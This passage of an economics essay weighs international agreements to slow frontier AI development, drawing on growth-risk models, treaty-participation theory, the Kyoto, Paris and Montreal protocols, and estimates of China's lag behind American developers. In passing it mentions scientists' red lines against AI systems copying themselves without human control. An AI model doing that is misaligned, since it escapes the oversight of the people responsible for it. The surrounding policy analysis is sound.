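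Slower development is another way to pay for safety, because people give up income they would otherwise have had sooner. Most of the cost during the pandemic was also lost activity, not spending on medicine. Jones's method can therefore set an upper limit on how much growth to give up for an agreement, if someone can estimate how much risk the agreement would remove.

### Waiting to learn

An agreement may be worth having even if nobody knows how dangerous AI is, because a slower pace gives people time to find out. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors that can each switch to a new technology. The technology improves faster than the old one, but it may turn out to have very harmful uses, and a sector that has adopted it may be unable to go back. A sector should switch when

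gain this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck

In their example, the technology has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful. If it is, the harm appears after 20 years on average, half the sectors using it cannot stop using it, and the damage in each sector is one to five times its output. Each year without a disaster makes the technology look safer. By their formula, the estimated chance that it is harmful falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 per cent after 40.

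The next table gives the years until a sector adopts the technology, calculated from their formulas with the old technology improving by 2 per cent a year. In the last row, firms choose for themselves and count only the square root of the damage they would do, so damage of 4 counts as 2.

| | New technology improves 2.6% a year | Improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Least harmful sector, best for society | 18 | 9 |
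| Most harmful sector, best for society | 43 | 59 |
| Most harmful sector, firms choose | 31 | 40 |

The faster a technology improves, the later it should be adopted in sectors where the damage from a mistake would exceed the output. Mistakes do more damage as the technology becomes more capable, and a delay of a few years matters less because more of the benefit lies far in the future. Sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output should adopt a faster-improving technology sooner.

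The waiting times should not guide AI policy directly. In the model, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, which is why even the safest sector waits for years. The model also does not work if the technology grows faster than people discount the future, so it cannot handle growth of 10 per cent a year with the example's discount rate of 4 per cent.

The assumption about learning matters more. In the model, people learn about the danger as time passes, however little they use the technology. If they could discover the dangers only through use, a general delay would teach them nothing, and they would do better to try the technology in a few sectors first. Acemoglu and Lensman recognise this possibility and leave it for later research. It is a reason for an agreement on frontier AI to allow closely watched trials while limiting wide deployment.

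Regulation can also discourage useful work. Gans (2024) cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after it appeared that product liability might be extended. Some of the lost inventions might have been dangerous, but others would have helped patients.

### When going faster lowers the risk

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) reverses the usual argument for delay. It distinguishes state risk, which comes from living with a technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing it. Nuclear arsenals pose a state risk every year they exist. An experiment that might create a deadly virus poses a transition risk once, when scientists carry it out.

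Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage that lasts 20 years, with a state risk of 1 per cent a year. The total risk is about 18 per cent. If faster progress shortens the stage to 10 years, the total falls to about 10 per cent. Now suppose the danger comes from 20 experiments, each with a 1 per cent chance of disaster. The total is again about 18 per cent, whether scientists take 20 years or 10. Speed raises this total only if haste makes each experiment more dangerous. If haste doubled the risk of each experiment, the total would rise to about 33 per cent.

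Stopping for ever would avoid the experiments, but not the state risk from technology that already exists. Even a risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to 63 per cent over a thousand years. Growth can also make people safer, because as they get richer they value extra consumption less and their lives more, and so will sacrifice more for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that risk may therefore rise at first and then fall, a path they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve" after the curve Simon Kuznets proposed for inequality. Faster growth brings the safer period forward.

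In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in the blog post *Strategy* (2026), growth can still be too fast if the danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is more similar to Gan's than it appears. Gan's model includes both state and transition risk, and delay lowers the total risk only because safety knowledge builds up over time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for such a case, showing that if safety improves with time and not with the technology, accelerating only the technology can make survival impossible.

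The case for an agreement therefore depends partly on whether safety researchers can make progress without stronger models to study. If they can, a limit on capabilities gives them time; otherwise it also holds back their work and leaves people exposed for longer to the models that already exist. An agreement could reduce this problem by exempting safety research, medicine and other sciences. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves accept targeted measures that slow general progress only a little.

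They also assume in their main results that governments respond sensibly to danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) points out that the Kuznets curve can fail if countries don't coordinate. A rich country may be willing to pay heavily for safety and still race, because its own restraint would only partly protect it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a different case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He counts only people already alive, nearly all of whom will die of age or disease unless medicine improves enormously. He argues that for them, developing superintelligence is more like having a risky operation for a fatal illness than playing Russian roulette. In many of the scenarios he considers, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

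About 0.75 per cent of the world's people die each year. If safe superintelligence would have saved them all, a year's delay is worthwhile for people now alive if it raises the chance of a safe outcome by more than roughly 0.75 per cent of its present level. In Gan's scenario, one month's joint delay at racing speed raises that chance by about 8 per cent. Someone who accepted both Bostrom's premise and Gan's numbers would therefore want a long slowdown. Someone who accepted the premise would oppose one only if they thought delay improved safety much less than it does in Gan's scenario.

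### Why countries value the same agreement differently

Two governments can accept all of this reasoning and still want different limits. In Jones's first model, differences in consumption alone can lead to this disagreement, assuming people everywhere have the same *γ* of 2. The table shows how many years each country would want to use the AI and the total risk it would accept.

| Consumption per person | 10% growth, 1% yearly risk | Believes the risk is 2% | Expects only 5% growth |
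|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the United States | 4.5 years, 4% | None | None |
| Half as much | 11.5 years, 11% | 5.4 years, 10% | 10.8 years, 10% |
| One third as much | 15.5 years, 14% | 9.4 years, 17% | 18.9 years, 17% |

Poorer people gain more from extra consumption, so they should accept more risk for it. This alone suggests that China, where average consumption is much lower than in the United States, would want a looser limit. But if the Chinese government estimated the risk to be several times higher than the US government did, it might want the stricter limit despite China's lower consumption.

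Halving the growth a country expects from AI has the same effect on the total risk it will accept as doubling the yearly danger. A country with half of American consumption that expected only a quarter of the growth, or 2.5 per cent a year, would not want to use the AI at all. This may describe many countries that have no frontier developer. They would share fully in a catastrophe but doubt that much of the wealth would reach them, so they may support strict limits despite being poor. They would have more reason to let developers go faster if the developers credibly promised to share the benefits.

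The country with the leading companies is in the opposite position. It expects a large part of the prize, and a limit may take away a lead that it also values for military reasons. A common limit could benefit the members as a whole but leave this country worse off, and it would then sign only if the others gave it something in return.

### Governments, cartels and concentrated wealth

A large joint gain on paper is no use if governments can't run the agreement. When economists published their July letter on AI's economic effects, John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution replied that he was glad policymakers had never tried to steer the steam engine. The National reports that he also blamed government paternalism for holding back nuclear power in the United States, and asked why officials who struggle with infrastructure and basic education should do better with AI. Bryan Caplan, an economist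 at George Mason University, said he would favour guardrails for the people who build guardrails.

Neither was discussing a treaty against catastrophe, but the nuclear example applies to one. A safety regime can prevent accidents and also block a useful technology for decades, and voters notice an accident more readily than a cure that was never developed. According to The National, sceptics also point out that businesses developed spam filters, antivirus software and seat belts without waiting for officials to plan them.

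Those successes shared conditions that AI may lack. The driver who buys a seat belt gets most of the benefit, so carmakers could sell safety to their customers. A developer can't sell the public's survival, because it is a public good. Businesses also improved cars and software by learning from repeated accidents, which works only if society survives the first one. The sceptics' argument is therefore strong for ordinary harms from AI and weak for an irreversible catastrophe. Their argument is also a reason to keep an agreement narrow, with an end date that forces governments to review the evidence.

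George Stigler, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, above all to keep competitors out. A few companies that each stand to gain a great deal will organise and lobby for it, while millions of customers who each lose a little will not organise against it. Economists call this regulatory capture.

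Frontier AI fits Stigler's description well. A handful of companies have the money and expertise to shape the rules, and several of their chief executives have asked for regulation. Those companies could afford expensive tests and licences more easily than a newcomer could. But a rule that helps large companies can still be useful. In Gan's model, fewer developers also mean less risk, so the same barrier could raise profits and save lives. People who don't depend on the companies for money or information should judge whether a rule reduces the danger enough to justify the lost competition.

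Competitors who agree to slow down can be accused of running a cartel, because they are agreeing not to compete on the quality of their products, which may leave customers worse off. In 1969 the US government sued the large American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. A safety motive is not enough to make such agreements legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

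Developers who wanted to agree among themselves on a pace of development would probably need an antitrust waiver, a legal promise that the government will not treat the agreement as a cartel. A broad waiver would be risky, because companies that meet to discuss safety can also discuss prices. Governments could instead set a limit on that pace by law, so that companies would not need to bargain with each other. A limit on capability research differs from an ordinary cartel, which raises prices by selling less. In Gan's model, developers shift the computing power they save on research to serving customers, who get more of today's AI but wait longer for better models.

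Kaushik Basu, a Cornell economist and former chief economic adviser to the Indian government, says in Mint that a few very rich people using powerful AI to end democracy is a more realistic danger than AI agents turning on their creators. He supports a global agreement that includes China, but thinks the United States has no reason to rush ahead even without one. He notes that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so while it had a monopoly on them.

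Basu's argument gives reason to doubt that leaving the industry alone would preserve free competition, because a race with a large enough prize could end with one company or government in control. But an agreement that protected today's leaders could also concentrate wealth, so his concern supports limiting the leaders' power as well as their speed. He proposes a special tax on the wealth of the super-rich, with the proceeds going to people on low incomes.

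Such a tax might also slow the race a little. In Gan's model, a tax that took the same share of every developer's wealth would change nothing, because the prize would stay the same size relative to the rest of the business. If the tax took half the prize and left the ordinary business untaxed, the hurdle that racing developers set for a month's delay would fall from 8.25 to 5.75 per cent. The hurdle under a common rule is 0.25 per cent, so most of the incentive to race would remain.

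## Who joins and who stays out

An agreement can be worth far more than it costs and still attract few members, because countries can free-ride by staying out. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett worked out how many countries would sign and found that treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource. *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2006) sets out the simplest version of his argument.

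### Why three countries join and seven don't

Suppose ten identical countries each decide whether to restrain themselves. Restraint costs a country 2.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. A country acting alone would lose 1.5, so none does. If all ten restrained themselves, each would gain 10 − 2.5 = 7.5, for a total of 75.

Suppose some of them sign a treaty, and the members do whatever is best for them as a group. With two members, holding back would give each 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so they don't hold back. With three, it would give each 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so they do.

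| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 7.5 | – | 9 |

All members of a three-country treaty stay, because if one leaves, the other two give up and the country that left gets 0 instead of 0.5. A four-country treaty loses a member, because the other three carry on and the country that left gets 3 instead of 1.5. For the same reason, no outsider joins a treaty of three. The three members get 0.5 each and the seven outsiders get 3 each, for a total of 22.5 out of a possible 75.

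Every country would rather be one of the seven that stay out. The model doesn't determine which three join, so the countries may play a game of chicken before they have a treaty.

If restraint costs a country *c* and each country's restraint gives every country a benefit of *b*, the number of members is the smallest whole number that is at least *c*/*b*. This number doesn't depend on how many countries there are. If three of ten countries would join, only three of a hundred would, and they would achieve 3 per cent of the possible gain instead of 30.

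The next table keeps the benefit at 1 and varies the cost.

| Cost of restraint | Members | Total gain from the treaty | Gain if all ten took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 22.5 | 75 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 27 | 45 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

When restraint is expensive, members break even only if many take part. All of them stay because the treaty would end if one left. But expensive restraint also leaves little to gain from cooperating, and Barrett concluded that cooperation is widest when there is little need for it.

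The result also holds when countries don't face an all-or-nothing choice. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus lets the members of a climate treaty decide together how deeply to cut emissions. Each new member makes deeper cuts worthwhile for the group, but deeper cuts take every member further from what it would do alone and give it more reason to leave. In his simplest version, only groups of two or three countries are stable. Ten identical countries would form five pairs, and their average carbon price would be twice what they would choose separately but only a fifth of the best level for all ten. Nordhaus calls this the "small coalition paradox".

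Extra costs can even bring in more members. Suppose each member of the original treaty also pays 1 for inspections. Restraint now costs each member 3.5, so the treaty needs four members, and the total gain rises from 22.5 to 26, even after subtracting the 4 spent on inspections. McEvoy and Stranlund find this effect when enough countries share the problem. They also find that the cost of enforcement rules out some treaties. If restraint already cost each member 9.5, adding 1 for inspections would leave even ten members worse off than with no treaty.

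### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. It set no limits for developing countries, including China. The United States, then the largest emitter, signed but never ratified it. Canada, whose emissions were well above its limit, gave notice in 2011 that it would leave. Japan and Russia stayed but refused new limits after 2012.

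Under Kyoto, a committee could penalise a country that broke its emissions limit by reducing its quota for the next period, but the country could escape by leaving or by taking on no further limit. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) had criticised the negotiators for working on targets and timetables while giving little thought to participation or enforcement. Barrett pointed out that penalties for breaking the rules mean little if countries can leave without consequence, and warned that Kyoto might never take effect, or might not last. It took effect in 2005, and the countries that stayed bound by their limits met them as a group, helped by the collapse of heavy industry in eastern Europe in the early 1990s. World emissions kept rising, however, and by 2015 Nordhaus was calling the protocol "defunct".

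The Paris Agreement of 2015 required less, and nearly every country joined. Each government sets its own target, submits a new one every five years and reports on its progress, but faces no penalty for missing its target. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in 2026. No other country left with it in 2020, and leaving would have saved the others little. Together, the national targets are too weak to meet the agreement's goal of holding warming well below 2°C.

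These outcomes fit the choice Barrett describes between a "narrow but deep" treaty and a "broad but shallow" one. Even when everyone joins, members can free-ride by contributing too little. He still thought a broad treaty suited climate change better, because the total cost of cutting emissions falls when more countries share the work.

Two treaties are a weak test of the model, and it explains the departures of the United States and Canada better than the European Union's decision to stay in Kyoto after the Americans refused. Barrett also mentions a legal custom that countries should cooperate and a wish to behave as others do, which his calculations leave out. These two forces could bring a few more countries into an AI agreement than the model predicts, but he doesn't claim that they would get those countries to accept large sacrifices.

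### Requiring a minimum number of members

Many treaties contain a minimum-participation clause, under which they bind nobody until enough countries have joined. Suppose the ten countries in the first example draft a treaty that takes effect only if all ten join. A country that refuses gets 0 and a country that joins gets 7.5, so all of them should join.

The clause works only if the other countries would abandon the treaty when one refuses to join. If nine had signed and the tenth refused, the nine would get 6.5 each by dropping the clause and going ahead. Expecting this, the tenth would refuse and get 9. With these numbers, the threat to abandon the treaty is believable only when the clause requires three members, and three would have joined anyway. The clause can still keep the treaty from starting with too few members, since no country has to restrain itself before the others commit.

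The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after 55 countries ratified it, including industrial countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36 per cent of those emissions and Russia for about 17, so once the United States refused to ratify, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. The ratification threshold helped Kyoto survive, but it also let the last necessary member demand concessions. The Paris Agreement required ratification by 55 countries with 55 per cent of world emissions and met both conditions in less than a year.

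Both clauses applied only to the start of each treaty, and neither treaty lapsed when a large member left. An AI agreement could release every member if the United States or China withdrew. That would make leaving less attractive, but it would also let either government end the agreement for everyone.

### Two decisive countries and a prize

An agreement is easier to sustain when only two countries matter. Suppose restraint costs each country 1.5 and each country's restraint again gives both a benefit of 1. If both hold back, each gets 0.5. If one leaves, the other would lose 0.5 by continuing, so it stops too and both get 0. Each country is pivotal, meaning that its departure would end the other's restraint, so both stay and achieve the full possible gain.

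Barrett argues that cooperation is much harder to sustain among three countries than between two. Two countries can often keep an agreement by responding to each other's actions, even if they are free to renegotiate it. With three or more, if one country cheats, the others may prefer to forgive it, which makes the threat of punishment less credible. An AI agreement could start with only the United States and China, whereas a climate agreement needs dozens of members.

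A deal between two countries may also draw in others. The United States and China announced joint plans to cut emissions in 2014, the year before the Paris Agreement. Nordhaus treats the announcement as a possible example of a small stable coalition. Many people read the announcement as an attempt to spur less motivated countries into action, according to *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* (Gosnell and Tavoni, 2017).

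A country is pivotal only if its rival would stop holding back without it. A government that feared AI enough to hold back regardless would let its rival free-ride. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, this applies to the leading country, which in some cases pauses while the follower races.

The contest for first place creates a difficulty that Barrett's climate model lacks. In the example with ten countries, a country that stays out saves 2.5 by not restraining itself and gives up a benefit of 1, so it gains 1.5 whether three others hold back or nine do. Now suppose there is also a prize worth 10 that only one country can win, and every country still racing has the same chance of winning it. If all ten race or all ten hold back, each has one chance in ten.

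With four members, an outsider now gets about 3.2 more by staying out than by joining. With nine members, the difference is 10.5. Staying out gives the outsider 9 from the others' restraint plus a certain prize of 10, for a total of 19. Joining gives it 7.5 plus a one in ten chance of the prize, for an expected total of 8.5. The incentive to stay out grows as others join, so it is strongest for the last outsider.

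The prize also changes the case with two countries. If both hold back, each gets 0.5 plus an even chance of the prize, for an expected total of 5.5. If one leaves and the other responds in time, both race and each expects 5. But if the response comes too late, the country that left is certain to get the prize, and its total is 11. When a country quits a climate agreement, other governments can take years to respond without losing anything decisive. In AI, the prospect that one country's exit would end the agreement deters the two from leaving only if each learns quickly that the other has started again.

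Each side may also suspect the other of wanting to restrain only its rivals. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running", a Chinese telecoms analyst said of American AI companies in Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. The suspicion has some basis, because Amodei had combined his call for pacing with a demand for tighter controls on chip exports to China. In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer says that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. If she is right, China would stay out of a treaty that looked like containment even if its government shared the fear of catastrophe.

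### Does restraint by one country slow down the others?

Members of an agreement also have to consider that outsiders may respond to their restraint by doing more of what the agreement limits, which economists call leakage. When some countries limit carbon emissions, factories may move to countries without limits, and lower demand makes fuel cheaper for everyone else. If members cut emissions by 100 tonnes and outsiders emit 20 more as a result, leakage is 20 per cent. In the example with ten countries, 20 per cent leakage would lower the benefit of each act of restraint from 1 to 0.8, and the treaty would need four members instead of three to be worth having.

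AI development could leak in the same direction. Customers, engineers and investors might leave a country that slowed its developers, and rivals might speed up because they had a better chance of taking the lead. But leakage can also be negative, meaning that outsiders slow down too. In Gan's scenario, for example, the follower slows because it has less to copy once the leader stops.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimated in December 2026 that Chinese developers trail the leading American ones by 6 to 7 months and would trail by 13 to 14 months if they could not follow American work.

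The shorter estimate draws on data from Epoch AI, a research group that compares models' results across many tests. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models private for months, so the ChinaTalk analyst would add about two months to the estimated lead.

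The longer estimate starts from computing power. According to IFP, the leading American developers have about 16 times as much as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Past gains from extra computing power suggest that this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP attributes about 6.5 months of the difference to distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. ChinaTalk thinks followers gain a little more than that, because they can also buy last year's training data cheaply, copy methods that others have tested, and steal secrets.

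If a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. American developers that gave up half their computing power would cut the 13 months to just under 10. Their actual lead would be about 3 months if distillation still recovered 6.5 months for their rivals, or nearly 5 if it recovered half the gap, as it does now. Giving up three quarters would leave a lead of between zero and 3 months. This fits ChinaTalk's judgement that limits on computing power would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

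Delaying the release of new models would have a different effect. If Chinese developers gain six months from studying American models, and American companies keep each new model private for six months longer, both sides lose about the same amount of time. ChinaTalk expects the American lead to survive or even widen. But companies would keep building stronger models in private, so a release delay would not slow the race to develop them.

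ChinaTalk takes all this as support for American regulation that doesn't wait for an agreement with China. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, drew the opposite conclusion from a similar figure. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports him saying that America was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and so "every month counts". They disagree about whether the lead would last through a slowdown. Sacks's argument holds only if Chinese progress would continue when American progress stopped, and the evidence on copying counts against that, at least in the short run.

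The estimates have several weaknesses:

- Nobody has measured the effect of distillation directly. IFP relied on a few experiments, including some by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* looked at what three Chinese companies had used Anthropic's models for, and judged the actual impact "very mixed".
- Chinese companies may be better at saving computing power. ChinaTalk doubts that this explains much, because American developers can run more experiments and can copy Chinese ideas too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* similarly argues that borrowed ideas probably can't make up for a ten-fold shortage of computing power, partly because a follower that knows exactly what to copy still needs months to train a model.
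- The gap moves. Britain's AI Security Institute put the best Chinese open models 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. By November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* was reporting that it could widen to nine months as chip rental and distillation became harder.

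American companies are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says new defences have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, Chinese developers will fall further behind for now, but an American slowdown will hold them back less, because they will already be working on their own. Cutting China off therefore works against a unilateral American slowdown. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that the founder of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, told his staff in July that it would not use distillation, even though this was causing it to fall behind. He thought copying could narrow the gap but would hardly let the company take the lead.

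The estimates also measure only what Chinese developers can do, so they don't show how Beijing would respond to an American pause. It could treat the pause as its chance to win and spend far more on chips, or it could lose some of its own reason to hurry. The difference may hardly matter for modest safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in 2025 that the effect of such rules on the race is so small that "even the sign is uncertain". A long halt would have a larger effect, and Chinese developers would eventually have no American advances left to copy and would have to go ahead on their own. Leakage looks more likely to be negative than positive for a slowdown of a few months, but the case for bringing China into an agreement is much stronger if the slowdown lasts years.

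### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In the model with ten countries, each act of restraint makes everyone a little safer. Disaster might instead follow only when a certain threshold is crossed. If countries know where that threshold is, an agreement could be much easier to keep, since a country that crossed it would bring the disaster on itself.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this on 500 students at a German university, who played for money in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 10 chips at €0.10 and another 10 at €1, and put them into a common pool. Each player received €0.05 for every chip in the pool, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. Before contributing, the players proposed a target for the group and announced how much they would give, but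 neither was binding.

Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it lay within a range centred on 150, with every value equally likely, and a computer drew the actual value after they had contributed. In all five versions, each group would have earned the most by filling the pool to the top of the range.

| Threshold | Results for the ten groups | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
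|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 were sure to avoid it, 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 1 had a 7% chance of avoiding it, the rest none | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between the second and third rows, as the theory predicted. Suppose the others have done their part and the pool is about to reach the top of the range. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 but loses the €0.05 return on that chip, for a net gain of €0.95. If the range is 10 chips wide, holding back the chip raises the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of €1.50, so the player contributes. If the range is 20 chips wide, the expected loss is only €0.75, so the player keeps the chip. The gain and the expected loss are equal when the range is 15.8 chips wide.

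Mengesha says that cooperation also collapses when the consequences of crossing a threshold are uncertain. But Barrett and Dannenberg report from their earlier work that uncertainty about the size of the loss made no difference, while uncertainty about the location of the threshold reduced cooperation. Governments that disagree about how bad an AI catastrophe would be might therefore still cooperate if they agree about where the danger starts.

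Governments don't agree on how capable an AI model can become before a disaster is likely, and nobody can tell them. The red lines that scientists proposed in Beijing identify outcomes to avoid, such as systems copying themselves without human control, but not the level of capability at which those outcomes become likely. Two governments could sincerely accept such a red line and still each permit one more step, because any single step seems unlikely to be the fatal one. A treaty could set an exact limit instead, for example on the computing power used in training. This would make it clear who had broken the rule, but nobody would know where the danger lies, so a country that went slightly over the limit would still have little to fear except punishment.

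Players can cooperate under more uncertainty when the potential disaster is larger. If they had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the critical width would have been about 158 chips, and under the same theory they would have cooperated even with the widest range. A government that expected an AI catastrophe to destroy its country might therefore hold back even if the threshold were very uncertain, while one that expected a costly accident would not.

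Better tests of AI models could help by narrowing the range in which the threshold might lie. The results suggest that this helps little until the range is narrow enough, and then helps a great deal. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that warning signs of climate tipping points will be good enough, because they can miss a danger, raise false alarms or come too late to act on. Tests of AI models could fail in the same three ways. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews later experiments and finds that players cooperate more when they know a threshold exists somewhere than when there is none.

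The players were students who played once for a few euros, so the results may not carry over to governments. The game also leaves out an important feature of AI, because no player could gain anything by crossing the threshold first. A country that could gain by being first will find restraint harder than the students did.

Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the threshold is very uncertain, fear of crossing it no longer deters countries, so they must find ways to deter one another. Their example is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, whose members threatened to restrict trade with countries that stayed out.

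## Penalties and payments that bring countries in

In the example of ten countries, each gets 7.5 when all of them hold back, but a country that leaves gets 9, a gain of 1.5. If leaving were sure to bring a penalty larger than 1.5, every country would stay, and the penalty would never have to be imposed.

The nine could punish a country that left by giving up their own restraint, but they would each lose 6.5 by doing so. Nordhaus calls this threat an internal penalty because it uses only the choices already in the game. An external penalty uses something outside the game, such as a tariff on a country that hunts whales. He cites Barrett, who reviewed existing treaties and found that very few had made countries do much more than they would have done anyway, and that those few used external penalties.

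### What a penalty costs those who impose it

Suppose that each member that restricts trade with an outsider loses 0.1 and makes the outsider lose 0.2. A country that left the treaty of ten would lose 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, more than it would gain by leaving. But each of the nine remaining members would lose 0.1 for as long as the penalty lasted, so they would do better to lift it if they were sure the country would never return. If it did return, each would regain the benefit of 1 from its restraint, so the penalty is worthwhile when it has more than a one in ten chance of bringing the country back.

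A threat to penalize countries that stay out is more credible when members benefit from carrying it out. A large economy can profit from a moderate tariff, because foreign exporters cut their prices to keep their customers. Members may also want to keep out goods made under looser rules, because those goods undercut their own producers.

Trade restrictions work poorly for a small group. If three members restrict trade with seven outsiders, each member loses 0.7, more than the 0.5 it gained from the treaty, while each outsider loses only 0.6. With these numbers, a country prefers to join only if at least eight others are already members. The treaty therefore shrinks if it starts with too few members, and otherwise soon includes every country. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025), which models climate coalitions, also finds that sanctions do less to hold a coalition together when members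 bear half of the losses they impose.

Third countries can weaken a penalty by continuing to trade with the target. In the model of *Bystander on the Fence* (2026), sanctions can still hurt the target as much as intended only if the sanctioning country can offer the third country more than the target could afford to pay to keep that trade.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, most importantly CFCs, which were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Industrial countries had to cut their use first, and developing countries got ten more years. Members also had to stop trading CFCs and products containing them with countries outside the treaty. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem*, by Mavroidis and Tarr, reports that the protocol began with 46 countries and became the first environmental treaty in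 UN history that every country ratified.

The trade ban was credible because members gained from it. Without it, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold their refrigerators to members, and members would have lost jobs with no benefit to the ozone layer. As more countries joined, outsiders lost more of their export markets. South Korea, a large exporter of manufactured goods, joined in 1992.

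The ban was only one of the reasons countries joined. Chemical companies were developing substitutes for CFCs and stood to profit from selling them, and DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits to Americans of cutting CFCs would be many times the cost, even if no other country cut them. If a substitute lowered the cost of restraint in the ten-country example from 2.5 to 1.2, a country would gain only 0.2 by leaving, and a very light penalty would keep it in.

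Developing countries stood to gain less from the Montreal Protocol and faced higher costs. China and India stayed out until the industrial countries agreed in 1990 to set up a Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. The fund spent roughly $4 billion in its first thirty years.

The ten-country example shows how the fund and the ban work together. Suppose one poor country values each act of restraint at only 0.2. If it joined the other nine, it would get 10 × 0.2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and if it stayed out, it would get 1.8. Without a penalty, the others would have to pay it more than 2.3 to join. With a penalty of 1.8 for staying out, a payment of slightly more than 0.5 is enough, or about 0.06 from each of the nine. A penalty without a payment could also force the country in, but the country would then be worse off than if the treaty had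 never existed.

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to CFCs because only a few companies can make them. Haydn Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would forbid countries to import advanced chips unless an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. "Chips for Peace", a plan published in Lawfare, is even closer to the Montreal Protocol. Members would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of safe AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use export controls to stop non-members from undercutting them.

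A chip ban would be harder to sustain than the CFC ban. The CFC ban protected members' manufacturers from foreign competition, whereas a ban on selling chips would take customers away from members' own chip companies, which would lobby against it. Frontier models also have no good substitute. A country that gives up racing can use older or more specialised systems, but it can't win the race with them.

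Members of the Montreal Protocol also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. They decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible, because inspectors couldn't tell how a product had been made. An AI agreement would have the same difficulty with drugs or software designed by a model that broke its rules.

### Climate clubs

Nordhaus proposed a more general penalty for countries that stay out of a climate agreement. Members of his climate club would adopt a minimum carbon price, such as $25 a ton, through a tax or any other method. They would also put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, whether or not producing the goods caused emissions. It is a club in the sense that only members get its benefits, here access to one another's markets without the tariff.

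Nordhaus found that without a tariff, no stable coalition did more than the minimum. A fairly low tariff was enough to hold a large coalition together as long as the carbon price was no higher than about $50 a ton. Above that price, more countries would rather pay the tariff than the carbon price.

*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) tested the idea with trade and emissions data and compared it with carbon border taxes, which charge imports for the carbon emitted in making them. The best possible border taxes would achieve only 3.4 per cent of what a globally optimal carbon price could. A foreign factory pays according to its industry's national average, so it gains almost nothing by becoming cleaner. Border taxes also miss goods that never cross a border, and they lower the price of fuel in countries that don't tax it.

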